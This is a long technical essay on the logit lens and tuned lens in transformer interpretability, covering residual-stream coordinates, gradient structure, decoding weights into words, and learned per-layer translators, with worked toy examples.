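In their 2023 work on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model in this way, and its test loss of about 3.02 hardly changed. They also trained models with random rotations built into the reads and writes, and these did as well as ordinary ones. The loss does not depend on the overall orientation, so we would expect separately trained models to end up in different ones. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different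 random starting points. Their streams appeared to differ by a random rotation. In each copy, W_U had the same orientation as the stream, which is the only match the logit lens requires.

### A different rotation at each layer

Now let the rotation vary with depth, as in nostalgebraist's imaginary GPT-2. Write g_ℓ = R_ℓ h_ℓ for the stream of the disguised model after ℓ blocks. Substituting this into the update formula gives

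g_(ℓ+1) = R_(ℓ+1)R_ℓᵀ g_ℓ + R_(ℓ+1) F_ℓ(R_ℓᵀ g_ℓ)

The second term doesn't constrain the rotations, because the block's input matrices can absorb R_ℓᵀ and its output matrices can absorb R_(ℓ+1). The first term is the content already in the stream, which has to move from the old coordinates to the new ones. The skip path has no matrix to move it and carries g_ℓ forward unchanged, so R_(ℓ+1)R_ℓᵀ must equal the identity matrix, which is true only when the two rotations are the same. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, states the full condition, that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation.

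A block could still perform the turn itself. Writing R for R_(ℓ+1)R_ℓᵀ, it would have to add (R − I)g_ℓ on top of its normal output. If θ is the angle between g_ℓ and Rg_ℓ, the squared length of that extra vector is

‖(R − I)g_ℓ‖² = 2‖g_ℓ‖²(1 − cos θ)

A random rotation in 1,600 dimensions sends a vector in a random new direction, and the cosine between two random directions there is typically only about 0.025 in size. The block would therefore have to add a vector about √2, or 1.41, times as long as the whole stream. (The rotations between the Pythia-70m copies fit this figure. The overall size of R − I matched the value for a random rotation to within 0.1%.)

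A toy model with two dimensions and no normalisation shows how such a turn affects the readout. Let the rows of W_U be (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "sun", and let the stream be h = (2, 0.5).

| Stream vector | cat | dog | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5), the starting point | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| (3, 1), after adding (1, 0.5) | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| (−0.5, 2), after a 90° turn | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

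The starting vector h has length 2.06 and is read out as "cat". A block that adds (1, 0.5), a vector of length 1.12, strengthens that readout. To turn the stream by 90°, a block has to add (−2.5, 1.5), which has length 2.92, and the readout becomes "dog". This rotation would only put the same content in new coordinates, and later blocks would need different input matrices to read it.

Another obstacle to rotating the whole stream is the number of neurons it takes, since the feed-forward network must read every direction and write it back. It can copy a number with a pair of neurons, because GELU, GPT-2's activation function, satisfies GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. The stream of the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 directions, so copying all of them this way takes 3,200 neurons, half of those in a block.

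The block also receives only a normalised copy of the stream. In the toy model, (2, 0.5) and (4, 1) point the same way, so they are identical after normalisation and the block writes the same vector for both. But a 90° turn requires adding (−2.5, 1.5) to the first and (−5, 3) to the second. If the block writes (−2.5, 1.5), (4, 1) moves to (1.5, 2.5), a turn of only 45°. This matters less if the vectors at a given depth all have similar lengths.

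These requirements are strong evidence against an abrupt change of coordinates but only weak evidence against a gradual one. Rotating a vector by an angle θ requires adding a vector 2 sin(θ/2) times as long. If a 90° rotation is spread evenly over 48 blocks, each block needs to add a vector only about 3% as long as the residual stream vector. A block can also rotate only a few directions, which takes fewer neurons. Addition therefore gives good reason to expect neighbouring layers to have similar coordinates, but much less reason to expect this of layers 5 and 45.

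### Putting the missing matrix into the skip path

Ashkboos and colleagues came to this problem while trying to shrink trained models. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to rotate the stream so that its last few coordinates carried little information. They then deleted those coordinates along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices.

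They initially planned to use one rotation for the whole model, which would have required no extra computation. They "quickly saw" that the signals at different blocks were not aligned, and that each block needed its own rotation. So they followed the derivation and inserted the product of one rotation's transpose and the next rotation into every skip path, around both the attention and feed-forward parts. None of the model's existing matrices can absorb this product, so the altered model performs an extra multiplication on each skip path whenever it runs. Before any slicing, it makes the same predictions as the original.

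The deletions save more computation than the extra matrices use. With 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B needed 64% of the original computation on consumer graphics cards. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.32 to 4.60.

Ashkboos and colleagues' "not aligned" result is compatible with a shared basis, because PCA measures where the stream varies and not what its directions mean. Suppose that in the toy model the early layers vary mostly along the "cat" axis and the late layers mostly along the "dog" axis. PCA would show a 90° difference between them, even though neither word's axis had changed. The result does show that the directions of greatest variance change with depth, but not whether the model moved old content to new directions or just started using others.

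### The part of the gradient that every block shares

So far, addition explains why blocks might keep whatever basis they start with, but not why that basis should suit W_U. The 2017 argument from image networks started from the loss at each layer. Following the training signal backwards leads to a similar conclusion and shows more clearly what competes with it.

We again leave out the final normalisation, and write δ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the final vector. Training moves the vector along −δ, the downhill direction from the 2017 argument. This direction is the correct token's row of W_U minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. If the toy model's final vector is (2, 0.5) and "cat" is correct, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and δ is about (−0.21, 0.18), so the loss falls fastest along (0.21, −0.18), towards "cat" and away from "dog".

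Consider a block with two more blocks after it. Its output enters the final sum directly, and it also changes what the later blocks read. If J_a and J_b are the matrices of derivatives of those two blocks, the gradient for the first block's output is

(I + J_a)ᵀ(I + J_b)ᵀ δ = δ + J_aᵀδ + J_bᵀδ + J_aᵀJ_bᵀδ

The first term, δ, comes from W_U alone and is the same for every block at a given position. It always pushes a block to write what W_U can read. The other terms come through the later blocks and push the block to write what those blocks will turn into the right answer. A plain network has only the last term, where the signal has passed through every later block.

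The gradient always includes the direct term, but other terms can outweigh it. If a later block reads the first coordinate and subtracts twice its value, the gradient for an earlier block changes from (−0.21, 0.18) to (0.21, 0.18), and training pushes that earlier block to write *away* from "cat". This is correct because the later block will reverse the sign. With n later blocks there are 2^n terms, only one of which is direct, so their relative sizes have to be measured.

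Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) examined that balance in *Backward Lens* by applying the logit lens to gradients. They took 100 prompts, chose a new target answer for each, and ran one training step on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. At every layer, this step produces a vector like the one above. The update scales the vector by each neuron's activation and subtracts the result from the feed-forward network's output weights. Since the gradient points away from the target, the target should be the *least* probable token. For the prompt "Obama grew up in" with the target "Paris", it was in most layers of the small GPT-2. Some of the other readings were related words, such as "Macron". In the largest GPT-2, the target was consistently among the least probable tokens for the gradient at the prompt's last token.

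In these trained models, the terms that pass through later blocks usually don't obscure the direct one. The exceptions were in the lower layers, where some gradients were hard to interpret. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the early layers need a further change of coordinates.

They also tried editing the model without the gradient. They took the target token's row from the output matrix W_U, scaled it by the neurons' activations, and added it to the output weights of a single feed-forward network. This changed the answer to a given prompt about as well as established editing methods did, but it carried over to paraphrases less well than one of them, ROME. Adding a row of W_U in the middle of the network evidently still raises the right token's score at the end.

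Both experiments start from a trained model, in which the blocks already have their coordinates, so they can't show how that arrangement arose while W_U was still changing. If the blocks' initial weights are small, the J terms are also small and the direct term dominates early in training, which would favor W_U's directions. This is a plausible origin for the shared basis, but neither experiment tests it.

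### Weights that decode into words

If training keeps adding multiples of W_U's rows to the output weights, we should be able to decode those weights into words without running text through the model. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, had already found that many of them can be decoded this way.

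A feed-forward network's output is the sum of its neurons' fixed output vectors v_i, each multiplied by that neuron's activation m_i. Multiplying v_i by W_U gives a fixed list of token scores, and the input text changes only the activation that scales them. Geva and colleagues sampled ten of these vectors from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing examined the 30 top-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. The top tokens for one GPT-2 vector included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi", and those for another included relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose".

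In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens fit some pattern, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In WikiLM the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The comparison with random vectors is needed because people find patterns in almost any list of 30 words. Patterns of meaning covered 24.9% of the top tokens for GPT-2's real vectors and 4% for the random ones. Readable vectors occurred in every layer, including the earliest.

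Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 vectors and increased their weight, which reduced the toxicity of the model's text by almost half. This effect agreed with the vectors' word lists, and it is stronger evidence than the lists because the change had to pass through the rest of the network before it reached the output.

Adding the vectors made them harder to read. For the complete output of a feed-forward network in GPT-2, the share of top tokens with a pattern fell to 11.8%, excluding punctuation and function words, compared with 36.7% for single vectors. Each output mixes thousands of scaled vectors, and in WikiLM's last layers a few extreme ones dominated the total. This matters for the logit lens because the residual stream is an even larger sum. It also fits the view of Elhage and colleagues, who don't consider the stream the fundamental object to study and prefer to multiply out the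 weights to see what each component contributes.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the method to all of a model's weight matrices, including those that read from the stream. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they multiplied attention heads' matrices by the embedding matrix on both sides to score every pair of tokens. The top pairs for some heads were about gender, geography or spelling, but the researchers picked these examples by hand from 384 heads.

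Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the top three layers of a 12-layer GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, then decoded the changes in the weights. Changes in the matrices that read from the stream often gave words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Changes in the matrices that write to it did not, which they called curious. Katz and colleagues' analysis of gradients suggests a reason. Updates to an input matrix are combinations of the stream vectors it reads, which were already in vocabulary terms. Updates to an output matrix are combinations of gradients. Here the gradients came from a new classifier that had replaced W_U, so their direct term no longer pointed towards words.

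Dar and colleagues also compared versions of BERT trained from different random starting points. They projected the weights of two versions, each through its own embedding matrix, and paired the layers whose projected weights were most strongly correlated. Each layer generally matched the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matches looked random. This is good evidence that the layers within each model share a basis. If every layer had settled on its own arbitrary rotation, projecting them all through one embedding matrix would not have aligned the two models' layers.

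A more demanding test gave a weaker result. It passed vectors from one GPT-2 model into the top layers of a second GPT-2 model that could classify film reviews, using only the two models' embedding matrices to translate. Accuracy reached about 70% in three of the eleven runs and was no better than guessing (50%) in the other eight.

Weights in early layers can also be readable for a different reason than weights in late ones. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output projection, so an early neuron's vector may resemble the row for "coffee" because that row is the word's input embedding, rather than because the neuron is helping to predict "coffee".

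### Content that doesn't last, or that W_U doesn't read

The skip path carries old content forward, but later additions can cancel it. In the toy model, a block that reads the first coordinate of (2, 0.5) and writes (−2, 0) leaves the stream at (0, 0.5). The logit lens gives "cat" before this block and "dog" after it. The earlier contribution is still a term in the final sum, but another term cancels it. Virtual weights have the same limitation. The product for blocks 2 and 20 is exact, but a block between them may add a term that cancels its effect. Researchers have had to measure how often this happens in trained models.

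Clearing out a direction in the residual stream and using it again for something else saves space, which is scarce. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a model with 50 blocks, the neurons on each side outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and everything that passes from one side to the other has to go through the stream. Reusing a direction also changes its meaning, even without a rotation of the whole stream.

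Other content also lasts but is used by later blocks rather than by W_U, such as a record that "Ralph" came before "Vaughan", which a later attention head can read. The gradient favours writing this record through the J terms, because the record's value depends on what a later block does with it. The direct term doesn't reward the record, and penalises it if it raises the score of a wrong token. Training should therefore tend to put such records in directions where W_U has little response.

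### Hewitt's objection to "linearity"

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt argues that the additive structure does not justify the logit lens. Many researchers call the residual stream linear, but when Hewitt asks what it is linear *in*, he finds no very useful answer.

A late vector is the sum of all the earlier outputs. But adding a vector v to the stream at some layer doesn't simply change the final vector by v, because every later block then reads a different input and writes a different output. In the toy model, suppose the stream is at (2, 0.5) and a later neuron is inactive until the first coordinate passes 2.5. Above that, it subtracts six times the excess from that coordinate. If we add nothing, the final vector is (2, 0.5), which reads as "cat". If we add (1, 0) to strengthen "cat", the stream reaches (3, 0.5), the neuron subtracts 3, and the final vector is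 (0, 0.5), which reads as "dog".

Hewitt adds that a plain network can also be described as a sum, by giving the latest layer's output a weight of one and all earlier outputs a weight of zero. If being a weighted sum of outputs made a network linear, every network would be linear. Hewitt also thinks linear reads don't help much, because a complicated function that begins with a matrix multiplication is still complicated. The last layer is not a linear function of the middle ones, so we can't assume in advance that the logit lens is valid.

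Hewitt is right that we can't use additivity to predict how later blocks will respond. Elhage and colleagues accept a version of this. In attention-only models, they can hold the attention patterns fixed and treat the rest as linear, but they say the GELU function prevents them from doing the same with feed-forward networks. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a linear map that reproduces the model's output for any single input, but the map is extremely different a short distance away from that input, so a linear description may be of little use even where one exists.

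Hewitt's comparison with plain networks is less convincing, because the weights of one and zero are what distinguish the two kinds of network. In a residual network, each block's output has a weight of one in the final sum, so applying W_U to it gives an actual share of the logits, apart from the scaling by the final normalisation, and the block's gradient contains the direct term. A plain network has neither, because the weight is zero. Hewitt also denies that feed-forward networks write linearly, but that argument uses a formula with a normalisation after the output matrix. A standard pre-norm block normalises its input instead, so its output is exactly the sum of neuron vectors that Geva and colleagues decoded.

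Much of the disagreement is about what the logit lens measures. If it measures how much the stream so far contributes to the final logits, it requires only addition, and the nonlinearity of later blocks is irrelevant. Most people who use the lens, however, want to know what the model would currently predict. That interpretation requires later blocks to leave the contribution mostly intact, which the architecture does not ensure, so Hewitt's demand that they justify it by experiment is fair. Hewitt also suspects that skip paths make it easier for training to find functions that exploit the additive flow of information, and the direct term in the gradient is a plausible mechanism.

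## Models on which the readout failed, and the learned correction, 2021 to 2023

Skip paths make it easy for a model to keep the coordinates that W_U reads, but they don't guarantee it. Within a year of the first readings of GPT-2, nostalgebraist had found models of much the same design on which the logit lens returned mostly nonsense. A learned correction, the tuned lens, later made those models readable. A readout can fail because the middle layers use different coordinates from the last one, because a constant is missing, or because a few numbers are very large. The tuned lens can correct for all of these at once, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

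### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021, nostalgebraist added a note to *interpreting GPT* announcing a notebook that tried the lens on more models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. These included the GPT-Neo family, which the research group EleutherAI had trained as an open alternative to GPT-3. The plain lens produced nothing useful on GPT-Neo. In a forum discussion in November 2022, Aryaman Arora reported that it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, though results were somewhat better for the larger GPT-Neo models. Arora attributed this to the stream staying in a strange basis until the last block has run.

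The notebook also tried a variant of the lens that keeps the last block:

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_(L−1)(h_ℓ))

One variant passes the vector from layer ℓ straight into the last block and then applies the usual readout. It therefore includes any routine adjustment by the last block that W_U depends on. Nostalgebraist reported that this variant helped dramatically with some models, but Belrose and colleagues found it only partly successful on GPT-Neo. When GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, was run on a passage from a well-known abstract, the variant gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. A bad reading is hard to interpret here, because the last block normally receives the output of the block before it and may not work well on a vector from, say, layer 10.

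The lens failed differently on BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the *input* token. This doesn't help predict the next token, but it is little evidence that these layers use a different basis from the output. In a model with tied embeddings, a vector that still points mostly along its input token's embedding will score that token highest. The lens may be reading such a vector correctly, at a layer where the model has not yet replaced the input token with a prediction of the next one.

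### A missing constant

Participants in the forum discussion also found a simpler oddity in GPT-Neo, whose token embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Arora had measured an average cosine of 0.96 between the embeddings of different tokens in the 125-million-parameter model, compared with 0.225 in the smallest GPT-2. Another participant traced this to one large vector that all the embeddings share. The embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine from 0.93, by this participant's measurement, to 0.0024.

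To see what a shared vector does to a readout, write each embedding as c + e_t, where c is the mean and e_t is what distinguishes token t. With the lengths above, e_t is about 3 long. GPT-Neo uses the same matrix for its output, so if we leave out normalisation and read the embedding of token x directly, token t gets the score

(c + e_t) · (c + e_x) = c·c + c·e_x + e_t·c + e_t·e_x

The first two terms are the same for every t, so they have no effect on the probabilities. The last term is the useful one, and for the input token it is about 3 × 3 = 9. The remaining term, e_t·c, is a bonus or penalty for token t that doesn't depend on the text. A token whose e_t has a cosine of 0.3 with c gets a bonus of about 3 × 11 × 0.3, or 10, and scores higher than the input token. This agrees with Arora's finding that reading GPT-2's embeddings through its output matrix returned the input token almost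 every time, while reading GPT-Neo's returned the same token whatever the input.

The same thing can happen in the middle of a network. In the toy model with rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "sun", let the final vectors for two texts be (2, 0.5), read as "cat", and (0.5, 2), read as "dog". Suppose the later blocks add (4, 0) to every vector, so an earlier layer holds (−2, 0.5) and (−3.5, 2). The logit lens reads both as "sun". Adding (4, 0) to each corrects both readings. The directions keep their meanings, since a larger first coordinate still favors "cat". The difference between the two texts is (1.5, −1.5) with or without the constant. A quarter-turn would change that difference, so adding a constant could not undo it.

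The forum measurement covers only the embeddings, so it doesn't show how much of the shared vector survives into the middle layers. To supply the average output of the later blocks, which the logit lens leaves out, Belrose and colleagues first propose a lens that learns one constant vector per layer:

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They also measured how strongly the plain lens favours some tokens regardless of the text. They averaged each token's probability under the lens over a whole dataset, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two. For GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens typically underestimated the probability of tokens the model favours by a factor of 16 to 32. By comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits.

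A bias this large undermines the interpretation of successive layers as updates to a model's beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that others can predict, but someone who knew which tokens the lens undervalued could predict which probabilities would tend to rise in later layers and profit by betting against the lens. The bias measure doesn't identify the cause, however, because a rotated stream would also make the lens favour the wrong tokens. Low bias also isn't enough to make a readout informative, since a lens that ignored the text and always gave each token its overall frequency would have no bias.

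### Outlier coordinates and drifting covariance

A transformer's residual stream often contains a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest, and these can easily distort a readout. They are unevenly distributed over the layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4.

Suppose the toy stream has a third coordinate, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 0.1) for "dog". The vector (2, 0.5, 0) scores 2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". If the third coordinate rises to 20, "dog" scores 2.5 and overtakes "cat", although its row gives that coordinate a weight of only 0.1. Even if that weight were 0, the large coordinate would still affect the readout through normalisation. RMSNorm divides (2, 0.5, 0) by about 1.2 but (2, 0.5, 20) by about 11.6, which brings the two scores so close together that the lens gives "cat" and "dog" nearly equal probabilities. The model's own predictions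 don't suffer if it cancels the large coordinate before its last layer. As with a missing constant, the meaning of the first two coordinates has not changed.

Belrose and colleagues' third concern is that the pattern of variation changes with depth. A covariance matrix records how much each pair of coordinates varies together across tokens. They computed one for each layer of Pythia 12B and compared layers by taking the cosine between their matrices, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. The two outlier coordinates dominated the comparison, but with those removed, the similarity between two layers fell smoothly as the distance between them grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which is the layer W_U was trained to decode.

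This is what they mean by representational drift, but covariance measures it only indirectly. Like the PCA directions in SliceGPT, covariance can change even when every direction keeps its meaning. It can also miss a real change of coordinates, because rotating a set of vectors that varies equally in all directions leaves their covariance unchanged.

### The tuned lens

To correct for the drift, Belrose and colleagues added a learned matrix to the learned constant:

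W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own pair (A_ℓ, b_ℓ), called a translator. A_ℓ can rotate the stream, stretch it, remove an outlier coordinate or mix coordinates in any other linear way. A_ℓ starts as the identity matrix in every translator, so training begins from a plain logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026), which applies the method to images, writes the corrected vector as h + Wh + b, starts W at zero, and uses weight decay to pull each translator back towards making no change.

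Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the translators to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at layer ℓ. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, because a probe trained on the actual words may learn patterns in language that the model hasn't learned. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and all of a model's translators can be trained in less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

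The lens could instead have learned a new output matrix for each layer, as Alain and Bengio's probes did for image classes. One reason to keep W_U is that, for the largest GPT-2, A_ℓ has only 2.56 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues tried new output matrices, training took considerably longer and often ended with worse perplexity.

Keeping W_U also makes the result more informative. If we ignore normalisation, the lens scores token t as the dot product of that token's row in W_U with A_ℓ h_ℓ. The same matrix therefore converts the directions of all 50,257 tokens. If the row for one word lies halfway between the rows for two others, its converted direction also lies halfway between theirs. A separately learned output matrix has no such restriction, so a good readout through A_ℓ shows that the arrangement of words in W_U also fits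 the middle layer, up to a linear map.

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens on every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the last block kept for both lenses, it gave sensible tokens at layers where the logit lens gave none. On the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, it did better with or without the last block. These comparisons tested only the full correction against none, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the constant and how much from the matrix. For the early layers of a much newer model, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the matrix was effectively the identity and the constant accounted for the whole gain.

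### How far a translator carries

A more direct test of drift is to train a translator on one layer and use it on another. If the two layers represent content in the same way, the translator should work about as well on both. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the resulting increase in cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the lens assigns to the real next token. In Pythia 12B the penalties were generally low, especially between nearby layers. They grew as the layers' covariances became less alike, with a rank correlation between penalty and covariance similarity of −0.78 (Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1).

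This agreement makes the covariance result more convincing, because the penalty depends on the words that can be read from the stream and not just on the directions in which the stream varies. But the outlier coordinates affect both measures. The penalty was higher when translators trained on a layer with outliers were applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. A rotation between the layers would not by itself obviously explain this asymmetry.

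Translators also kept working after the model was trained further. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On a set of conversations, translators trained on LLaMA and combined with Vicuna's own W_U did about as well as translators trained on Vicuna. On general web text, they were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the translators trained on Vicuna. This fine-tuning therefore mostly preserved the layout that pretraining produced.

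Belrose and colleagues also used Pythia 6.9B to repeat two older experiments first done on residual image classifiers. When they removed one of its 32 blocks at a time, only the first was crucial, and removing any other hardly affected perplexity. They also compared each block's output with the gradient of the loss. At every layer, the output pointed at least slightly in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but those of random vectors of the same dimension rarely exceeded 0.0006. So the 2017 argument that blocks write partly in directions that reduce the loss applies to at least one language model too. Both results are compatible with a slow drift in the representation across layers.

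### Whether the model uses the directions the lens uses

A probe can predict a model's output from features that the model itself ignores. To check whether the tuned lens does this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream whose erasure most changed the lens's output, measured by KL divergence. They found the direction with the largest effect, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions inside the model, ran the remaining blocks, and measured the change in the model's final output.

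To erase a direction, they replaced the stream's component along it with that component's average over the dataset. Setting the component to zero would have mixed the effect of losing information with the effect of removing a constant. For example, a component that is always close to 50 carries almost no information about the text, but zeroing it shifts every vector by about 50 and may ruin the output.

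At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction tested had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Every direction affected the model by at least 0.002 bits, including those with almost no effect on the lens.

The correlation covers only the size of the effects, so a second experiment tested their direction. In Pythia 160M, it replaced the content of the ten most important directions at each layer, at one token, with content from a different text, then compared how the probabilities from the lens and from the model shifted. The agreement increased with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. The translators therefore find directions that the model uses, and do so slightly better than W_U alone. Neither test shows that A_ℓ recovers what a direction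 means *at* layer ℓ, since both measure effects on the final output.

### Linear maps between any two layers

In the same month as Belrose and colleagues' paper, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues published a simpler version of the correction in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They used linear regression to find the matrix that brings the vectors at layer ℓ closest, in squared distance, to the vectors at a later layer, rather than training a map to match probabilities. They fitted one matrix for every pair of layers in the largest GPT-2 and in the 24-layer BERT, using one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. For BERT, they masked the word at that position, so the model had to predict it.

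They compared each fitted map with the logit lens, which uses the earlier vector unchanged. The fitted map was better everywhere. At every layer of GPT-2 up to 44, its top token matched the model's final top token at least 20 percentage points more often than the unchanged vector's did. In BERT, the unchanged vector was almost useless over the first ten layers. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]", BERT's final guesses were months such as "september". At layer 12, the unchanged vector gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while the fitted map gave "2009", "2008" and "2010".

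Kao and colleagues' earlier success with BERT was on complete sentences, where the right output was a copy of the input. At a masked position there is no input word to copy, and these results show that BERT's output layer can't read the early vectors there on its own.

Yom Din and colleagues also scored how well the maps predict the later vector itself. Their measure, r², is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true values, averaged over coordinates. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. By this measure, using the earlier vector unchanged as the prediction failed completely between most layers of BERT, and they took this as a sign that every block modifies the vector substantially. It is not evidence of a changed basis, though, because a constant offset alone can make r² very low. If every coordinate of the later vector is exactly three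 standard deviations higher than in the earlier one, the score is 1 − 9 = −8.

The fitted maps have no separate constant term, but they can produce one from any coordinate that hardly varies, so they leave open the same question as the tuned lens. Maps fitted on Wikipedia also worked on news, and vice versa, losing 5.5% to 8% of their precision on GPT-2 and almost none on BERT. They therefore capture something general about the model, not just the topics in the text they were fitted on.

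### What a successful linear correction proves

The usual interpretation of these results is that the middle layers use their own coordinates and the learned matrix translates them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) states a strong version, in which each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match W_U. The architecture permits this, but the account omits the part of the gradient that pushes every block towards the directions W_U reads. The success of a linear correction doesn't establish that this account is correct.

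The success of the learned correction shows that a linear map can recover a good guess at the final prediction from the middle of the network. Belrose and colleagues compare their method to model stitching, in which researchers join the bottom half of one trained network to the top half of another with a learned affine map (a matrix plus a constant). Stitching works with little loss even for networks that began training from different random starting points, which there is no reason to expect to share coordinates. Since an affine map can bridge two unrelated coordinate systems, we can't infer from its success between two layers of one model whether their raw coordinates agreed.

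A linear map can also perform part of the computation of the blocks it replaces. Suppose the early stream at "Barack" holds only that token's embedding. A suitable A_ℓ can map the direction for "Barack" to the direction that W_U decodes as "Obama", and do roughly the same for many other common pairs. The tuned lens would then output "Obama" before any block had computed it, so the prediction would come from A_ℓ rather than from the stream. Yom Din and colleagues found more linear structure than the skip path alone could explain, but did not establish why. One possible explanation is that the later blocks do predictable work.

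A map between layers can be useful for predicting the later vector without being a change of coordinates. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) fits maps that first compress the vector to 1% of its dimensions, which for the largest GPT-2 would mean 16 numbers instead of 1,600. These maps can't be changes of coordinates, which must be reversible, because the compression loses information.

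Training a correction to match the final layer causes a related difficulty. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess network in which, on some puzzles, the right move emerges at an intermediate layer but is not the final output. The paper uses neither the tuned lens nor Yom Din and colleagues' maps, because their training penalises the disagreement with the final layer that the paper is looking for. Later critics of the tuned lens also found that it tends to skip intermediate concepts and show the final answer early.

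The penalty does not remove all disagreement. Halawi and colleagues had used the logit lens to show that when a prompt contains examples with wrong answers, a model's earlier layers are often more accurate than its last one. Belrose and colleagues found the same with the tuned lens on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the plain lens had been too unreliable to try. In all three, accuracy after calibration peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance at the last layer. A lens that only guessed the final output would not have shown this peak, so the earlier layers held linearly recoverable information that was more accurate than the final output.

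A more restricted correction can help identify why a readout failed. If adding a constant fixes the readout, the basis was not the problem. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) also allows scaling, using a "diagonal" tuned lens that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor and adds a separate constant to each. This lens can shrink an outlier or supply a missing average, but it can't mix coordinates, so it can't undo a rotation. The share of the error it removed rose with depth in every model, with a correlation of at least 0.61. One plausible reason is that most of the error in early layers comes from predictions the model has not yet made, which rescaling can't supply.

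A learned correction can also make a readable layer harder to read. *LatentLens* tested tuned lenses on visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image in a language model that accepts pictures. The tuned lenses scored at most 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens on one of four models and scored lower on the other three. In a model where the logit lens already worked fairly well, tuning helped at early layers but lowered scores by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. A matrix that only undid a change of coordinates should not have lowered the scores at those layers. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token prediction, which may have little to do with what an image patch shows.

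### Comparing weights from different layers

Drift also matters to researchers who study weights without running the model, because they often compare the weights of distant blocks directly. If an early neuron writes the vector w and a late neuron reads with the vector r, the virtual weight between them is r · w, and it remains correct despite drift. But if a block in between reads the content along w and rewrites it along another direction, the main connection runs through that block, and r · w doesn't include it.

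One proposed remedy uses the tuned lens's translators to build a map M between the two layers, then computes r · Mw. But the translators learn only what helps predict the next token. A map for other content, such as a record of the current word for a later attention head to copy, would need a different training target.

Belrose and colleagues tried the simplest version of this idea, passing a weight vector through its layer's translator before decoding it with W_U. They scored each list of top tokens by how similar its words were to one another, and compared the weights of a small Pythia model with shuffled copies. The tuned lens raised the scores, but mostly for the shuffled weights as well. For the vectors that feed-forward neurons write, the average rose from 0.080 to 0.163 with the real weights and from 0.069 to 0.153 with the shuffled ones. By their own figures, the gap between real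 and shuffled weights widened for five of the eight kinds of vector and narrowed for the other three, including both kinds from the feed-forward output matrix, although they describe the benefit as consistent. Both lenses appeared to do poorly on larger models.

They also used the two lenses to pick out neurons in OPT-125M that promote offensive words, then switched off the top 20. The share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic fell from 0.50 to 0.43 with neurons picked using the logit lens, and to 0.39 with those picked using the tuned lens. On four other small models, neither method made a significant difference.

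## Whether the individual coordinates mean anything, 2022 to 2026

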